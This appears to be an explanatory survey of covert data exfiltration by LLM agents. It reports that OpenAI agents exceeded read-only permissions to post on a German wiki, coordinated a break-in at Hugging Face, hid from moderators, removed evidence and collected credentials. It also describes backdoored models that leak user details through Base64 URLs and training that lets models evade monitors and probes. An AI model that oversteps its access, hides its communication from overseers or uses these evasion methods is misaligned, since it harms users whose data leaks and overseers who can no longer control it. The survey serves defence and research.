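*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* describes an attack in which the attacker trains an open model to leak data, publishes it, and waits for people to install it with access to the web and to saved information about the user. The attack doesn't depend on the model obeying instructions in a web page. Ordinary terms from a chosen subject, such as livestreaming or dementia care, trigger the leak. The model then looks up the user's saved details and sends them to the attacker's server in what looks like a search request, while also answering the user's question.

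The researchers trained three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The leak started in 94.3% to 98.8% of the questions that contained the trigger, depending on the model, the subject and the number of trigger words. It started by mistake in at most 1.2% of 5,000 general questions. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell by less than 1%. Scores fell much more on some tests for the models in *TrojanStego*, which had to hide data in their choice of words.

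Part of the reason is that this attack hides very little. The attacker chose the encoding, Base64, which doesn't constrain the wording of the answer and can carry far more data. A 45-character line with a name, a city and an email address takes 360 bits and becomes 60 characters of Base64, whereas the secrets in *TrojanStego* held 18.8 bits. The paper doesn't report the payload in bits. It counts a leak as successful once the model has looked up the saved details and then sent a request to the attacker's server, whether or not the encoded text was correct.

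The defences in the experiment were three filters on the material that the agent retrieves. One ranks search results by relevance and discards the rest, and the other two, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, look for planted instructions. The researchers used them to test whether the attacker's server could send back text that would lead the user to reveal more. Between 81% and 87% of these replies got past the ranking and one of the other two filters. None of the filters inspected outgoing requests, so the experiment doesn't show whether a monitor would have noticed the Base64. The paper recommends inspecting outgoing requests, along with a rule that a model can't both read private memory and contact an outside server without explicit permission.

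The paper also estimates that an attacker could collect about 7.8 of ten personal details over five turns of conversation. The researchers calculated this from the separate success rates, and they call it an upper bound because it assumes the user answers every follow-up question. Even under that assumption, the formula printed in the paper gives only 5.2 to 6.5 details.

### When the choice of link gives the user away

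A model can also reveal private information through requests that contain none. As the four-link test showed, a website's owner can infer what an agent is looking for from the link it opens. Liang and colleagues turned this into a full attack. They added a reference link to 2,600 web pages that agents tended to visit early in a search. The link led to an attacker-controlled site that offered a choice of topics, each leading to a page of narrower ones. In their example, an agent researching why influenza can be deadlier than COVID-19 for children picks "Biological Mechanisms" over "Clinical Outcomes", then "Immune Response" over "Pathogenesis". From these choices, the attacker knows roughly what the user asked.

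The attacker wrote every address on the site and decided which topic each one stands for. The addresses contain nothing about the user, and the agent has no payload, code or intended receiver. It opens the page that best fits its task, and from that choice the attacker can infer that one topic is much more likely than the rest. The leak doesn't depend on the model's propensity to hide information, and the task determines how much is revealed.

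Liang and colleagues ran the attack on four agents with three models each. On 500 questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 94% of trials produced a usable trail of choices. The attacker recovered the main concepts of the user's question from those trails with an average F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of concepts found, and 1 is perfect. For user profiles built up over several turns of conversation, the score was 0.80. To check that the recovered information came from the choices, the researchers replaced one agent's choices with random ones, and the attacker's F1 score for that agent on the StackExchange questions fell from 0.81 to 0.10.

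The attack needed about 6.5 rounds per question. If every round offered four topics, the choices could carry at most 13 bits in total, which is enough to single out one of about 8,000 topics.

Offering more links at once doesn't help the attacker. Accuracy dropped from 93.8% with four links to 50% with sixteen, even though the topics were distinct. If the wrong guesses are spread evenly, four links convey about 1.6 bits and sixteen only about 1.0, although the theoretical maximum doubles from two bits to four. The attacker was also less accurate when agents signaled the same four options by the order in which they opened pages (68% correct) or by timing (59%). The agents in these tests were looking for useful pages. A model deliberately following a code wouldn't need the topics to be distinct, so it might get closer to the maximum.

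Four published defences, including one that filters tool inputs and outputs, lowered the F1 scores by at most 0.03. They screen for private text, planted instructions or actions that don't fit the task, and opening a relevant link is none of these.

Liang and colleagues had more success with a defence that fetches every link on a page and lets the agent choose among local copies. The attacker's score fell to 0.39, and the number of page fetches rose more than fourfold. The defence is close to the masking Lampson proposed in 1973, because the requests for those pages no longer depend on the private task. The attacker still saw requests for the right topics, but couldn't pick them out from the others.

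### Harmless queries that add up

In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) measured the same kind of unintended leak in search queries. They wrote 1,001 research tasks, most of which require an agent to combine a company's private documents with the public web. Another language model acted as an observer. It saw only the agent's web queries, in order, much as a search company would, and tried to infer facts contained in the private documents.

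In one example, the agent searches twice for the 2020 growth in online traffic at a business called Lee's Market. It then finds the answer, 15%, in a private document and uses that figure in a third query to look up something else that was 15%. No single query reveals the growth figure for Lee's Market, but an observer who reads all three can infer it.

With the small open model Qwen3-4B, the observer got at least one private fact fully or partly right in 34.0% of tasks. Telling models to protect private information had inconsistent effects, and training only for better answers made the leaks worse. Training that also penalised leaks reduced the rate to 6.5% and raised task accuracy from 48.7% to 58.1%, so much of the original leakage was unnecessary.

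Nobody devised an encoding in this study, and no monitor screened the queries before the agent sent them. The researchers counted leaked facts but didn't convert them to bits. The result complicates monitoring for hidden messages because ordinary queries already reveal private facts by accident. A model could deliberately reveal a private fact by searching for something related to it, and the query would look like the agent's normal work.

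### Restricting which addresses a model may open

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a safeguard against leaks like the one in *Silent Egress*. ChatGPT opens a page automatically only if a separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found the page's exact address on the public web. Otherwise, ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. OpenAI decided against allowing only well-known sites because many of them redirect visitors to other sites, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that users might learn to ignore them.

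A new address that a model writes to encode a secret will almost never be in the crawler's index, so ChatGPT won't open it without the user's approval. The model can still choose among addresses in the index, and picking one of *N* carries up to log₂(*N*) bits, as with a choice among search results.

In this calculation, *N* is the number of pages whose visits the receiver can see, not the size of the whole index. For most attackers, those are the pages on their own sites. The table compares choosing any address freely with choosing from lists of different lengths.

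| What the model can choose | Most bits per visit |
|---|---|
| Any 250 characters, at six bits each | 1,500 |
| One of 1,000,000 indexed pages | 19.9 |
| One of 1,000 indexed pages | 10.0 |
| One of 36 indexed pages | 5.2 |

The restriction therefore removes most of the capacity per visit, and doubling the number of indexed pages adds only one bit. But an attacker can accumulate bits over repeated visits. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security blog, points out that a site with 36 indexed pages has one for each letter and digit. According to the post, OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in the restriction in its technical paper.

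The blog post suggests preventing an agent from opening the same address twice in a session. With 36 pages, an agent that opened all of them in a chosen order could then send at most about 138 bits per session. If the order were lost, the receiver would learn only which pages the agent had opened, at most 36 bits.

In July, Willison (2026) described a case in which outsiders got Claude's page-fetching tool to reveal a user's name, home city and employer by following links. Anthropic told them it had already found the problem internally, and it has since stopped the tool from following links inside fetched pages. This rule is stricter than the one in Anthropic's developer documentation, which allows addresses from earlier fetch results. In a separate blog entry, Willison reported that OpenAI had begun offering personal accounts a Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing requests that could carry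 data.

### No direct test of a model's own code

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published direct test of covert encoding in tool-call arguments. In such a test, a frontier model would hide a message in its search queries, code or API parameters, using a method of its own choice, while a monitor inspected the calls. The experimenters would then measure how many bits per call reached the receiver. Several studies include parts of this design.

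Rippin and colleagues came close to such an experiment. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to build a hidden channel and gave it a research paper that described a suitable method. The model wrote working code for sending and receiving, even when it had to find the paper online or set up a missing component itself. But it used the tools only to build the channel, and sent the hidden message to another agent in prose. The monitor had access to that prose but to none of the tool calls. The researchers ran very few trials. They recommend monitoring tool use as the most effective defence. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) describes the evidence that agents can build secure channels with tools as "preliminary".

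*MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) includes 126 scenarios, 81 of them attacks in which a planted instruction tells an agent to encode a credential and send it out. In some attacks, the model encodes the credential itself, and in others it calls a tool to do the encoding. A detector that read only the output ranked an attack above a harmless case 52% of the time, barely better than chance. However, the researchers chose the encodings, the models were small and open, and the experiment measured detection, not how much data could get through.

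*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) tests a filter for everything an agent sends out. Metere wrote fifteen programs that hide data in text, images, sound or the timing and size of messages, and measured how many bits survived the filter. Nothing survived except a limited amount in the average brightness of images. Since ordinary programs hid the data, the result doesn't show which methods a language model would choose, or how well it would use them.

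The table compares these studies with the others that measured outgoing text or requests. It also includes the incident game of Dineen and colleagues, in which monitored models developed their own code but used it in written updates rather than tool calls.

| Study | Who chose the encoding | What carried the information | Who inspected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | Attacker | Web addresses | Nobody in the main runs |
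| *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* | Attacker | Web addresses | Nobody |
| Liang and colleagues | Attacker | Choice of link | Four defences, in separate runs |
| Gurung and colleagues | Nobody | Search queries | Nobody |
| Revankar and colleagues | Researchers | Answers and tool calls | Several detectors |
| Metere | Researcher | Outgoing messages and media | A filter |
| Rippin and colleagues | Model, from published methods | Messages to another agent | A monitor that saw only the messages |
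| Dineen and colleagues | Models | Updates to another agent | A monitor that read each update separately |

In the studies where tool calls carried the information, either an attacker or the researchers chose the encoding, or the information was not encoded. In the studies where models chose the encoding, the information was in prose.

Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposes an experiment that would fill much of the gap. Agents from different companies would try to coordinate secretly while a detector examined their messages, tool-call arguments and timing. The agents would keep changing how they encoded information to avoid detection. The detector's false-alarm rate would be limited to 1% of normal cases, or 0.1% in a stricter version. Ghanem would measure the hidden information in bits per round by comparing what one agent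 meant to send with what its partner recovered. The paper, submitted in August 2026, contains only placeholder results, which are labeled as placeholders.

For search queries, a test of this kind would also have to check that each query still finds the right pages, because a model can hide much more information in queries that don't need to find them.

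## Cases seen in running systems

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI began putting notes, links and answers into web addresses and commands, where other agents could find them. Nobody had asked them to, and OpenAI had meant most of them to work alone. These cases are therefore evidence about whether agents tend to do this unprompted, which attacks and tests that give a model a code to use hardly measure.

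OpenAI describes one set of cases in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026). From May, agents in training left each other messages on an internal service that supplies software packages. In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test created a new message board there and used it to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Outside researchers found a second set of cases on public websites, where agents with ordinary research questions had been trading results. The researchers think the two groups of agents were probably separate.

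### What outside researchers recovered

Most of the public messages were on DSE wiki, a German-language programming site that had received about twenty edits in the previous decade. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues published on collusion.wiki on 4 September, reports about 18,000 posts by AI agents. News reports give lower figures for the wiki, from "more than 15,000" edits to nearly 17,000. The true total is probably higher than the researchers' count, because the sites don't reliably keep very short edits and some deleted pages can't be recovered.

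OpenAI had let these agents read the web but not write to it. Reuters explains that some older sites accept edits through unusual commands, which the agents used. A tool meant only for reading could then publish whatever the agent put in its request. *OpenAI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes this as a gap in read-only internet controls. An operator leaves the same gap when it counts the bits in a model's answer but not those in its tool calls.

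Zenity Labs' *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents* describes about a thousand more messages, each of which agents had written in Base64 inside a web address. Search engines indexed the addresses between 10 May and 20 July 2026. These dates only roughly indicate when the agents were active, because an agent may have written an address some time before a search engine found it. Most messages contained links to public data, usually with a short label, and a smaller number contained answers. The researchers think the agents were storing links and results for each other, since the messages contain little that resembles conversation. They also suspect that the addresses came from other, undiscovered message boards, because a search engine normally finds an address through a page that links to it.

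The evidence that OpenAI's agents wrote the wiki posts is strong. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, although anyone can choose such a name. *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* (ICTbusiness) reports that about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI and many other companies use. The timing is stronger evidence, because the agents abruptly stopped posting on 22 June, the day after visitors from internet addresses connected to OpenAI first came to the wiki.

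OpenAI then confirmed the main point in a statement on 5 September, which refers to an incident "where our agents wrote to several internet sites". Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints the full statement, which doesn't include the sites' names or the number of posts.

The evidence for the Base64 messages is more circumstantial. Zenity Labs attributes most of them to the same agents because they contain the same destinations and similar labels, and pass through some of the same outside services. About a third concern subjects that the wiki researchers hadn't reported, such as the results of a South African cycle race. These look like further rounds of the same kind of task, but the researchers call that unconfirmed. A few dozen are tests that contain nothing to identify their author. OpenAI's agents probably wrote most of the thousand, but the full number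 is unconfirmed.

### When OpenAI noticed

The table gives the two histories side by side, using dates from OpenAI and the wiki researchers, and from Zenity Labs for the Base64 addresses.

| 2026 | Internal service | Public websites |
|---|---|---|
| 11–12 May | An agent leaves the first note | Agents first try to edit a public wiki |
| Late May | Staff see an agent posting | Agents begin posting on DSE wiki |
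| 16–22 June | | Posting jumps, OpenAI visits, posting stops |
| 1–8 July | The service fails, OpenAI rebuilds it, and agents start a new board | Agents post on two more days |
| 19–21 July | An alert leads to an investigation and public disclosure | A search engine indexes the last known Base64 address |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside reviewers publish reports | The reports don't explicitly mention the wiki |
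| 4–5 September | | Researchers publish, and OpenAI confirms |

OpenAI first acted about six weeks after staff saw an agent posting on the internal service, and it was mainly responding to an outage. The agents had sent so much traffic that the service failed on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. It removed exposed passwords and keys and later rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the messages. By OpenAI's account, the leaders handling the outage didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. By 8 July, agents had made a new board by writing messages in folder names.

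It is less clear how OpenAI found out about the wiki. Nolan points out that the company's September statement doesn't say what it knew or when. The wiki's moderators had noticed the posts too, and began deleting them in June. The headline of Stan (2026), *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, fairly describes how the public learned of the case, because two researchers found the posts by searching the open web. But other people had already seen the posts, and either treated them as something to clean up or didn't tell anyone outside the company.

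OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the wiki case because it considered the case similar to misbehaviour it had already reported. Mowshowitz disagrees in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026), partly because the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face break-in never got to examine the wiki case. The wiki case is arguably more informative about tool calls than the break-in, because its agents' task was to look up statistics. The agents at Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, so it's less surprising that they looked for ways around restrictions.

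### Messages that anyone could read

OpenAI gives an invented example that it calls highly representative of the messages its agents put in web addresses. With the punctuation restored, the message reads `agent-07: answer(Q12)=42; need answer(Q19)=?`. That is 44 characters, or 352 bits at one byte per character. An agent writing openly could send far more in one request than the *TrojanStego* models hid in an answer, and it needed no special training.

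In Base64, the same message would take 60 characters. The agents were using a covert channel in the broad sense, because neither a package service nor a read-only web tool is meant for conversation. This was not steganography, because the messages were in plain text or a plain encoding that anyone who looked could read. They lasted so long because few people were looking. OpenAI had programs that read agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on the July test.

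Some agents tried to avoid interference. According to Nolan, the posts on the wiki included tips for hiding from human monitors. One agent noticed that an administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup page with a name starting with "ZZZ" so it would last longer. Some of the Base64 messages disguised the final site a request would reach. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a later study of the public traces from that break-in, found that agents also tried to remove evidence of their work.

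This makes it harder to dismiss the incidents as careless note-taking. At least some agents knew that people might stop them, and acted on it. They saved copies, disguised destinations and cleaned up. But the recovered messages don't show them hiding a second meaning in innocent text, which is what a test like *NEST* measures. They may have been unable to do anything subtler, or may have had no reason to try, since the readable messages were working.

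The searches also couldn't have found well-hidden messages. Von Arx and colleagues had public edit histories full of legible text, and Zenity Labs looked for addresses in a format it already knew how to decode. If an agent had sent a bit by searching for "clinical trials" instead of "drug trials", neither search would have found it. The thousand Base64 messages are therefore poor evidence about how many well-hidden messages there were, and the failure to find any is only weak evidence that there were none.

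### What the agents were trying to do

On the public sites, the agents' apparent motive was to finish an assigned task. Each task was a timed series of questions, usually five, about public data. The agents had time to prepare between questions but didn't know what the next one would be. Many received questions that other agents had already answered, so stored answers were useful. The first posts on the wiki were lists of useful links. The agents started to address each other directly and pool their answers on a large scale only about three weeks later.

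Von Arx and colleagues had to infer the motive from the posts because they didn't have the agents' private reasoning, which they say would be much better evidence. They also couldn't tell whether the task was part of training or a test. When Reuters reported on further sites, OpenAI had still not publicly explained why its agents used the sites as message boards.

OpenAI could read the agents' reasoning in the Hugging Face case and came to a similar conclusion. Its models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the break-in. The agents rarely gave up on a task that seemed impossible, and some looked for increasingly risky ways to solve it. Many already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the grading program also checked how they had found it, so they gained nothing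 by continuing to attack Hugging Face.

Some agents also stopped working on their assigned tasks and collected passwords or access that might help the group. One wrote in its reasoning that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Others saw what was happening and refused to take part. The goal of finishing the task is a better explanation for how the communication began than for everything the agents did afterwards.

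According to OpenAI, unauthorised communication often began when an agent left a note or file somewhere as a memory aid. Other agents found it and realised they could use the same place to talk. The first known note on the internal service asked whether anyone had found a missing file, and the agent's reasoning shows that it doubted anyone would reply. Unlike the accomplices in the prisoners' problem, who want to communicate from the start and only need a method, an agent here could put information into an argument before it had a receiver. The agents also hadn't agreed on a code, but plain English and Base64 can be read without prior agreement.

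OpenAI believes the behaviour grew out of training in which some agents were allowed to cooperate. It also found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common over one training run that contributed to the main model in the July break-in. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the agents had learned that other agents were useful and were trying to do well on a task, without needing any long-term aim of their own. An agent could then have a reason to send information even when its task is harmless.

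### Released products and other companies

An internal model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in, running with reduced safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part, and they too lacked the protections OpenAI gives its products. In a test designed after the incident, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases when the model had ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. That is encouraging, but OpenAI's figure doesn't cover leaving a note in a web address, which is a much milder act than breaking into a server.

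Thousands of OpenAI's agents were working on overlapping tasks at the same time, so a message left in a shared place had a good chance of reaching another agent that could use it. The same might be true when a company runs hundreds of agents on one large project, but an assistant answering one person's question about restaurants usually has no other agents to read its messages.

Other companies have disclosed incidents that are only partly comparable. Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, says in his post *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that Anthropic has found similar internal incidents. He says people "coaxed" Google's Gemini model into attacking some websites, so that case is weaker evidence of what a model does unasked. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that a group of Google DeepMind agents began to cheat while solving mathematics problems.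 This supports the idea that agents in groups look for shortcuts, but it doesn't establish that Google's agents sent each other messages in tool-call arguments.

Later reports have mostly expanded OpenAI's case. Within a week of the first report, Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents had reached twelve more websites, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers were still finding new ones. On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that agents it believes were OpenAI's had edited its wikis without approval. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) notes that the edits weren't on pages general readers see, and that the foundation found no sign of compromised systems or data. The foundation's belief is weaker evidence of OpenAI's involvement than OpenAI's own admission about the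 earlier sites.

The behaviour also continued after OpenAI tightened its controls. Green writes that the company paused training of its latest internal model in late September because an agent had used a basic network service to reach an outside chatbot. This time OpenAI caught the agent and announced the pause itself.

### How often it happens

The Hugging Face case provides the best available count of how many agents were running in total. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the incident with Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated on the unauthorised board. If "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 90,000, that is about 1% to 6% of the agents.

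This range is weak evidence of how often an agent would start sending messages on its own. Most of the 1,200 joined a board that already existed, and each new member made it more useful to the next. The agents also had very hard tasks and unusually large amounts of computing time. In training, OpenAI found cases where agents communicated without any tools for cooperation. It describes these cases as rare, but its summary doesn't give a number.

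The posts found on public websites don't give a rate per tool call. Calculating one would require a count of the calls in which agents sent nothing they shouldn't have, and those records are inside OpenAI. The number of known posts also depends partly on how hard volunteers search, and 18,000 posts could come from a few very active agents or from many that each posted once or twice.

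## What monitors and detectors catch

OpenAI's agents left thousands of messages that anyone could have read, but hardly anyone read them for weeks. Whether a message goes undetected depends on who is looking, what they can examine and how many false alarms they will accept. It also depends on what the sender has to work with, such as the private scratchpad and agreed code in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*.

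The table compares four ways to look for hidden messages.

| Method | What the monitor examines | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | One message at a time | A capable model or person |
| Counting | Patterns across many messages | A record of normal text |
| Probing | Numbers inside the model as it writes | The model's weights and some known secrets |
| Comparing readers | How much a message helps two different readers | A task the payload would help with, and a reader who can decode it |

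### A model that reads the text

The simplest automatic monitor is another language model that checks whether a message looks odd. Schulz and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to score each answer from 1 to 10 for whether it contained anything that didn't serve the task and seemed to be there for another reason. They counted an answer as covert if it scored 3 or less. With a stricter cut-off, some of these answers might have counted as detected.

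A model can learn to keep a monitor's suspicion score low. Schulz and colleagues trained a mid-sized open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with a reward that fell as this score rose. After about a hundred training steps, the model could almost perfectly hide values given in its prompt using Markdown, the markup for bold and italic text. In a second run, the model had to work out the values itself. It never learned to do that reliably, but its answers still ended up with the lowest suspicion score the monitor could give. A developer who trains a model against a monitor's score may therefore end up with a monitor that detects little.

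Monitors easily overlook these messages, but a short program that strips the formatting would erase all of them. Search queries also normally have no formatting.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out that judging text by its appearance can miss hidden content that looks completely normal and flag strange text that is a harmless by-product of training. They reproduce a passage of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 model worded so unusually that they can't tell whether it is harmless or an attempt at encoding.

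### Counting words across many messages

A monitor that counts words across messages needs a sample of normal text for comparison. For models' reasoning, Anwar and colleagues consider this requirement circular, because collecting harmless examples requires already knowing which ones are harmless. An operator's log of old queries has the same problem if the model was already hiding something in them. Queries from another model are a poor substitute, since normal wording varies considerably between models and between training methods.

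The monitor also has to identify which words to count. The earlier test of "clinical" against "drug" wrongly flagged a normal model about 3% of the time, but that rate applies only if the monitor has already picked out that pair. If the monitor has to test 1,000 pairs at the same error rate, it will wrongly flag about 30 of them in a normal model.

When a company downloads a model that someone else has fine-tuned, comparing its text with the original model's may not reveal whether it was trained to leak secrets. Honest fine-tuning also changes a model's wording, and Westphal and colleagues note that an attacker can train a model to leak secrets without changing its wording any more than honest fine-tuning does.

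### Looking inside the model

A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. A probe is a small program trained to read one particular thing from those numbers. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal and colleagues put known secrets into prompts and trained probes to reconstruct them from several layers. A secret tends to be easier for probes to read in a model that is about to leak it than in an ordinary model, especially in the later layers.

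The detectors were a linear probe, which can only add up weighted numbers, and a small neural network, which can pick up more complicated patterns. Both were run on the original, untampered model to set a threshold that it would exceed 5% of the time. A model counted as detected only if it exceeded the threshold at every tracked layer.

The table shows results for the five leaking models before and after further training to evade the probes. "Intact" is the percentage of four-character secrets that a receiver could recover completely.

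| Model | Intact before | Flagged before by | Intact after | Flagged after by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 40.0 | Both probes | 70.1 | Neither |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | Linear probe | 72.7 | Neither |
| Ministral 8B | 61.5 | Both probes | 79.2 | Neither |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.5 | Neural network | 68.3 | Neither |
| Phi-4 14B | 37.5 | Both probes | 58.2 | Neither |

Before evasion training, each probe missed one model, but together they caught all five. Westphal and colleagues then trained the models to evade detection by repeatedly fitting new linear probes and penalising a model whenever those probes could read the secret. After this training, neither the linear probe nor the neural network flagged any of the models, even though the neural network had not been used in the training. The models also became better at leaking the secret. Most lost little general ability, but Ministral scored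 19 points lower than the original model on a school mathematics test.

The rule about layers helped the evasive models, because a model went undetected if it looked normal at even one layer. Westphal and colleagues chose the rule to avoid flagging models that weren't leaking. They note that a defender could instead flag a model that looks abnormal at any single layer, which would catch more leaking models but raise more false alarms. The 5% rate describes only the original models, and a model fine-tuned for a legitimate purpose might exceed the threshold more often.

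Detection worked again when the researchers replaced the varied test prompts with a single template, "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?", and changed only the two blanks. As prompts from this template made up more of each 2,000-prompt batch, the secret became easier to read, until both probes could clearly separate all five evasive models from the originals.

A one-bit secret illustrates the reason. Suppose the model stores a 1 internally when the secret bit differs from some feature of the prompt, such as whether it opens with a question. Across varied prompts, the stored bit is a 1 about half the time whatever the secret is, so a probe that reads only the stored bit can't recover the secret. If every prompt opens with a question, the stored bit depends only on the secret, and the probe can recover it. Westphal and colleagues proved a general version under idealised assumptions. If the wording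 can vary by fewer bits than the secret contains, a model can't send the secret and keep its internal activity looking entirely normal.

This test requires access to the model's weights and to an untampered version for comparison, so most operators who reach a model through a company's API can't use it. It also works only if the model leaks during the test. An attacker who expected repetitive prompts could try to train the model not to leak in response to them, and the experiment doesn't cover that case. All five models hid their secrets in prose, and the researchers did not probe any model while it was writing a tool call.

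### Testing for the skill itself

Before looking for any particular hidden message, a developer may want to know whether a model can hide its reasoning at all. Asking the model to try is an unreliable test, since it may refuse or underperform. *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (Shiromani and three co-authors, 4 December 2026) instead looks for the ability through transfer, the effect that learning one task has on another. The method is meant to help developers judge how far to trust monitoring of a model's written reasoning.

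In principle, a model that could already hide information in tool calls might learn a closely related task unusually fast. In training runs by Schulz and colleagues, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, given worked examples to copy, needed 500 steps to learn to hide given values and 10,200 to learn to hide a calculation. Across the models that learned both, the calculation took between 2.4 and 20 times as long. With such a wide range, it would be hard to say what speed counts as unusual. Unusually fast learning also wouldn't show that any particular tool call contains a hidden message.

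### What a reader can do with the message

A payload is useful to its receiver only if the receiver can do something with it. Anwar and colleagues base their method on this. They compare the receiver, who can decode the message, with a sentinel, a trusted reader of similar ability who doesn't know the code. Both attempt the same task with and without the message. The steganographic gap is the receiver's gain minus the sentinel's:

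gap = (receiver with message − receiver without) − (sentinel with message − sentinel without)

Suppose a receiver with the code and a sentinel without it both use a search query to guess which of four cities a user lives in. Without the query, each is right 25% of the time. With it, the receiver is right 85% of the time and the sentinel 40%, perhaps because the query contains an open hint. The receiver gains 60 percentage points and the sentinel 15, so the gap is 45 points. Dividing this gap by the receiver's gain gives 0.75, so three quarters of the useful information in the query was available only to the receiver.

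If the query were `good vegan restaurants San Francisco`, both readers would be right every time and the gap would be zero, even though the query would leak the city completely. The gap measures how much of the useful information is hidden, so a monitor that relies on it still needs another way to catch open leaks.

In controlled experiments on models' reasoning, Anwar and colleagues found that the gap varied systematically with the strength of the encoding and the monitor's ability. They also showed that the gap could help detect and reduce hidden reasoning. By the same measure, the gap is about 69 points for the 228 updates in Dineen and colleagues' incident game that a careful reader would have passed.

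The gap depends on what readers do with the text, so it could in principle expose even a perfectly secure scheme, which no test of the text alone can detect. But the monitor has to choose a task that the hidden message helps with. If the message is a password and the task is to guess a city, neither reader gains anything and the gap is zero. The choice of sentinel matters as much. If the receiver read French and the sentinel didn't, a query in French would produce a gap even with nothing hidden in it.

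The method suits an agent that sends messages to another agent, because the operator can run both. The operator can give the same message to the usual receiver and to a fresh copy without the shared history, then compare their work. The operator can't run this test when the receiver is an unknown person reading a website's logs.

Schulz and colleagues used a related check to test whether models that hid a calculation relied on the hidden text. They altered one value in it and looked at the values that followed. Past the first three or four positions, no model returned to the true sequence. Most carried the error forward and the others lost track, so the models probably did rely on the hidden text. Unlike the gap, this check requires the researcher to know the code, since a random edit might miss the payload.

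### Rewording what nobody has found

An operator can also try to destroy hidden messages without detecting them, by having a second model reword everything. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) provided an early benchmark for this defence in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. They built several simple schemes that hid random bits in answers to everyday and mathematical questions. In one, the model began by stating its age, which stood for a number. Another chose among 16 opening sentences, and two adapted watermarking methods. They then had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the answers and tested whether a decoder could still recover the bits.

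Paraphrasing almost always left fewer than 2 bits of hidden information per answer, or at most about 3 bits per kilobyte of text on average. For comparison, one model's answers to the everyday questions had about 783 bits of entropy. Paraphrasing hardly changed the quality of answers to the mathematical questions but lowered it by 8% on the everyday ones. At 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5 reword GPT-4's output added about 5% to the cost, although it could lengthen the wait by half.

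One scheme hid 30 bits in an invented acronym, which was obvious enough for a suspicion check by GPT-3.5 to catch. Roger and Greenblatt then let the sender run the same check on its own answers and replace any that failed with ordinary ones. The sender still got an average of 2 bits past the paraphraser without looking suspicious. By their formula, that average means about 8% of the messages arrived whole. This may be enough for an attacker who wants one password and can try many times.

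The rate per kilobyte can't be applied directly to tool calls, either. Most of these schemes sent one message per answer, regardless of its length, so a short query could contain more hidden bits per kilobyte. The schemes were also simple and date from 2023, but Roger and Greenblatt built their encoders as programs that could call a language model, which probably made them stronger than a model of that time working alone.

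Rewording can work well on search queries. If the model chooses between `CCR8 clinical trials` and `CCR8 drug trials` to send a bit, a rewriter that turns both into `CCR8 trials` removes the bit and still finds most of the right pages. The rewriter can't change much in `CHS-114 conference 2025` because the name has to stay. Rewording also doesn't change what the model searches for or in what order. Information can remain in a message's content after its wording changes, which may be one reason pairs in the incident game still learned to communicate when a model paraphrased every update.

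A web address has to be exact, so a paraphraser can't reword it. It could remove parameters from the end, but some sites need them. Random identifiers pose a similar problem. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of a large prime number for encryption, where a paraphraser might identify the choice of number as a possible hidden message but be unable to produce another suitable one.

Programs can be only partly paraphrased. A formatting tool can delete comments, rename variables by a fixed rule and choose one of two equivalent forms, which would erase most of the watermark that Choi and colleagues put into Python files. Changing the order of operations is harder. Two commands that read different files can usually swap places, but a command that deletes a file can't move ahead of one that reads it. Roger and Greenblatt observe that telling these cases apart can take a deep understanding of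 the code. The paraphraser is meant to be a weaker model so that it can't recognise and preserve a hidden message, but a weaker model is more likely to get the order wrong. Roger and Greenblatt suggest coding standards that leave fewer choices to whoever writes the code.

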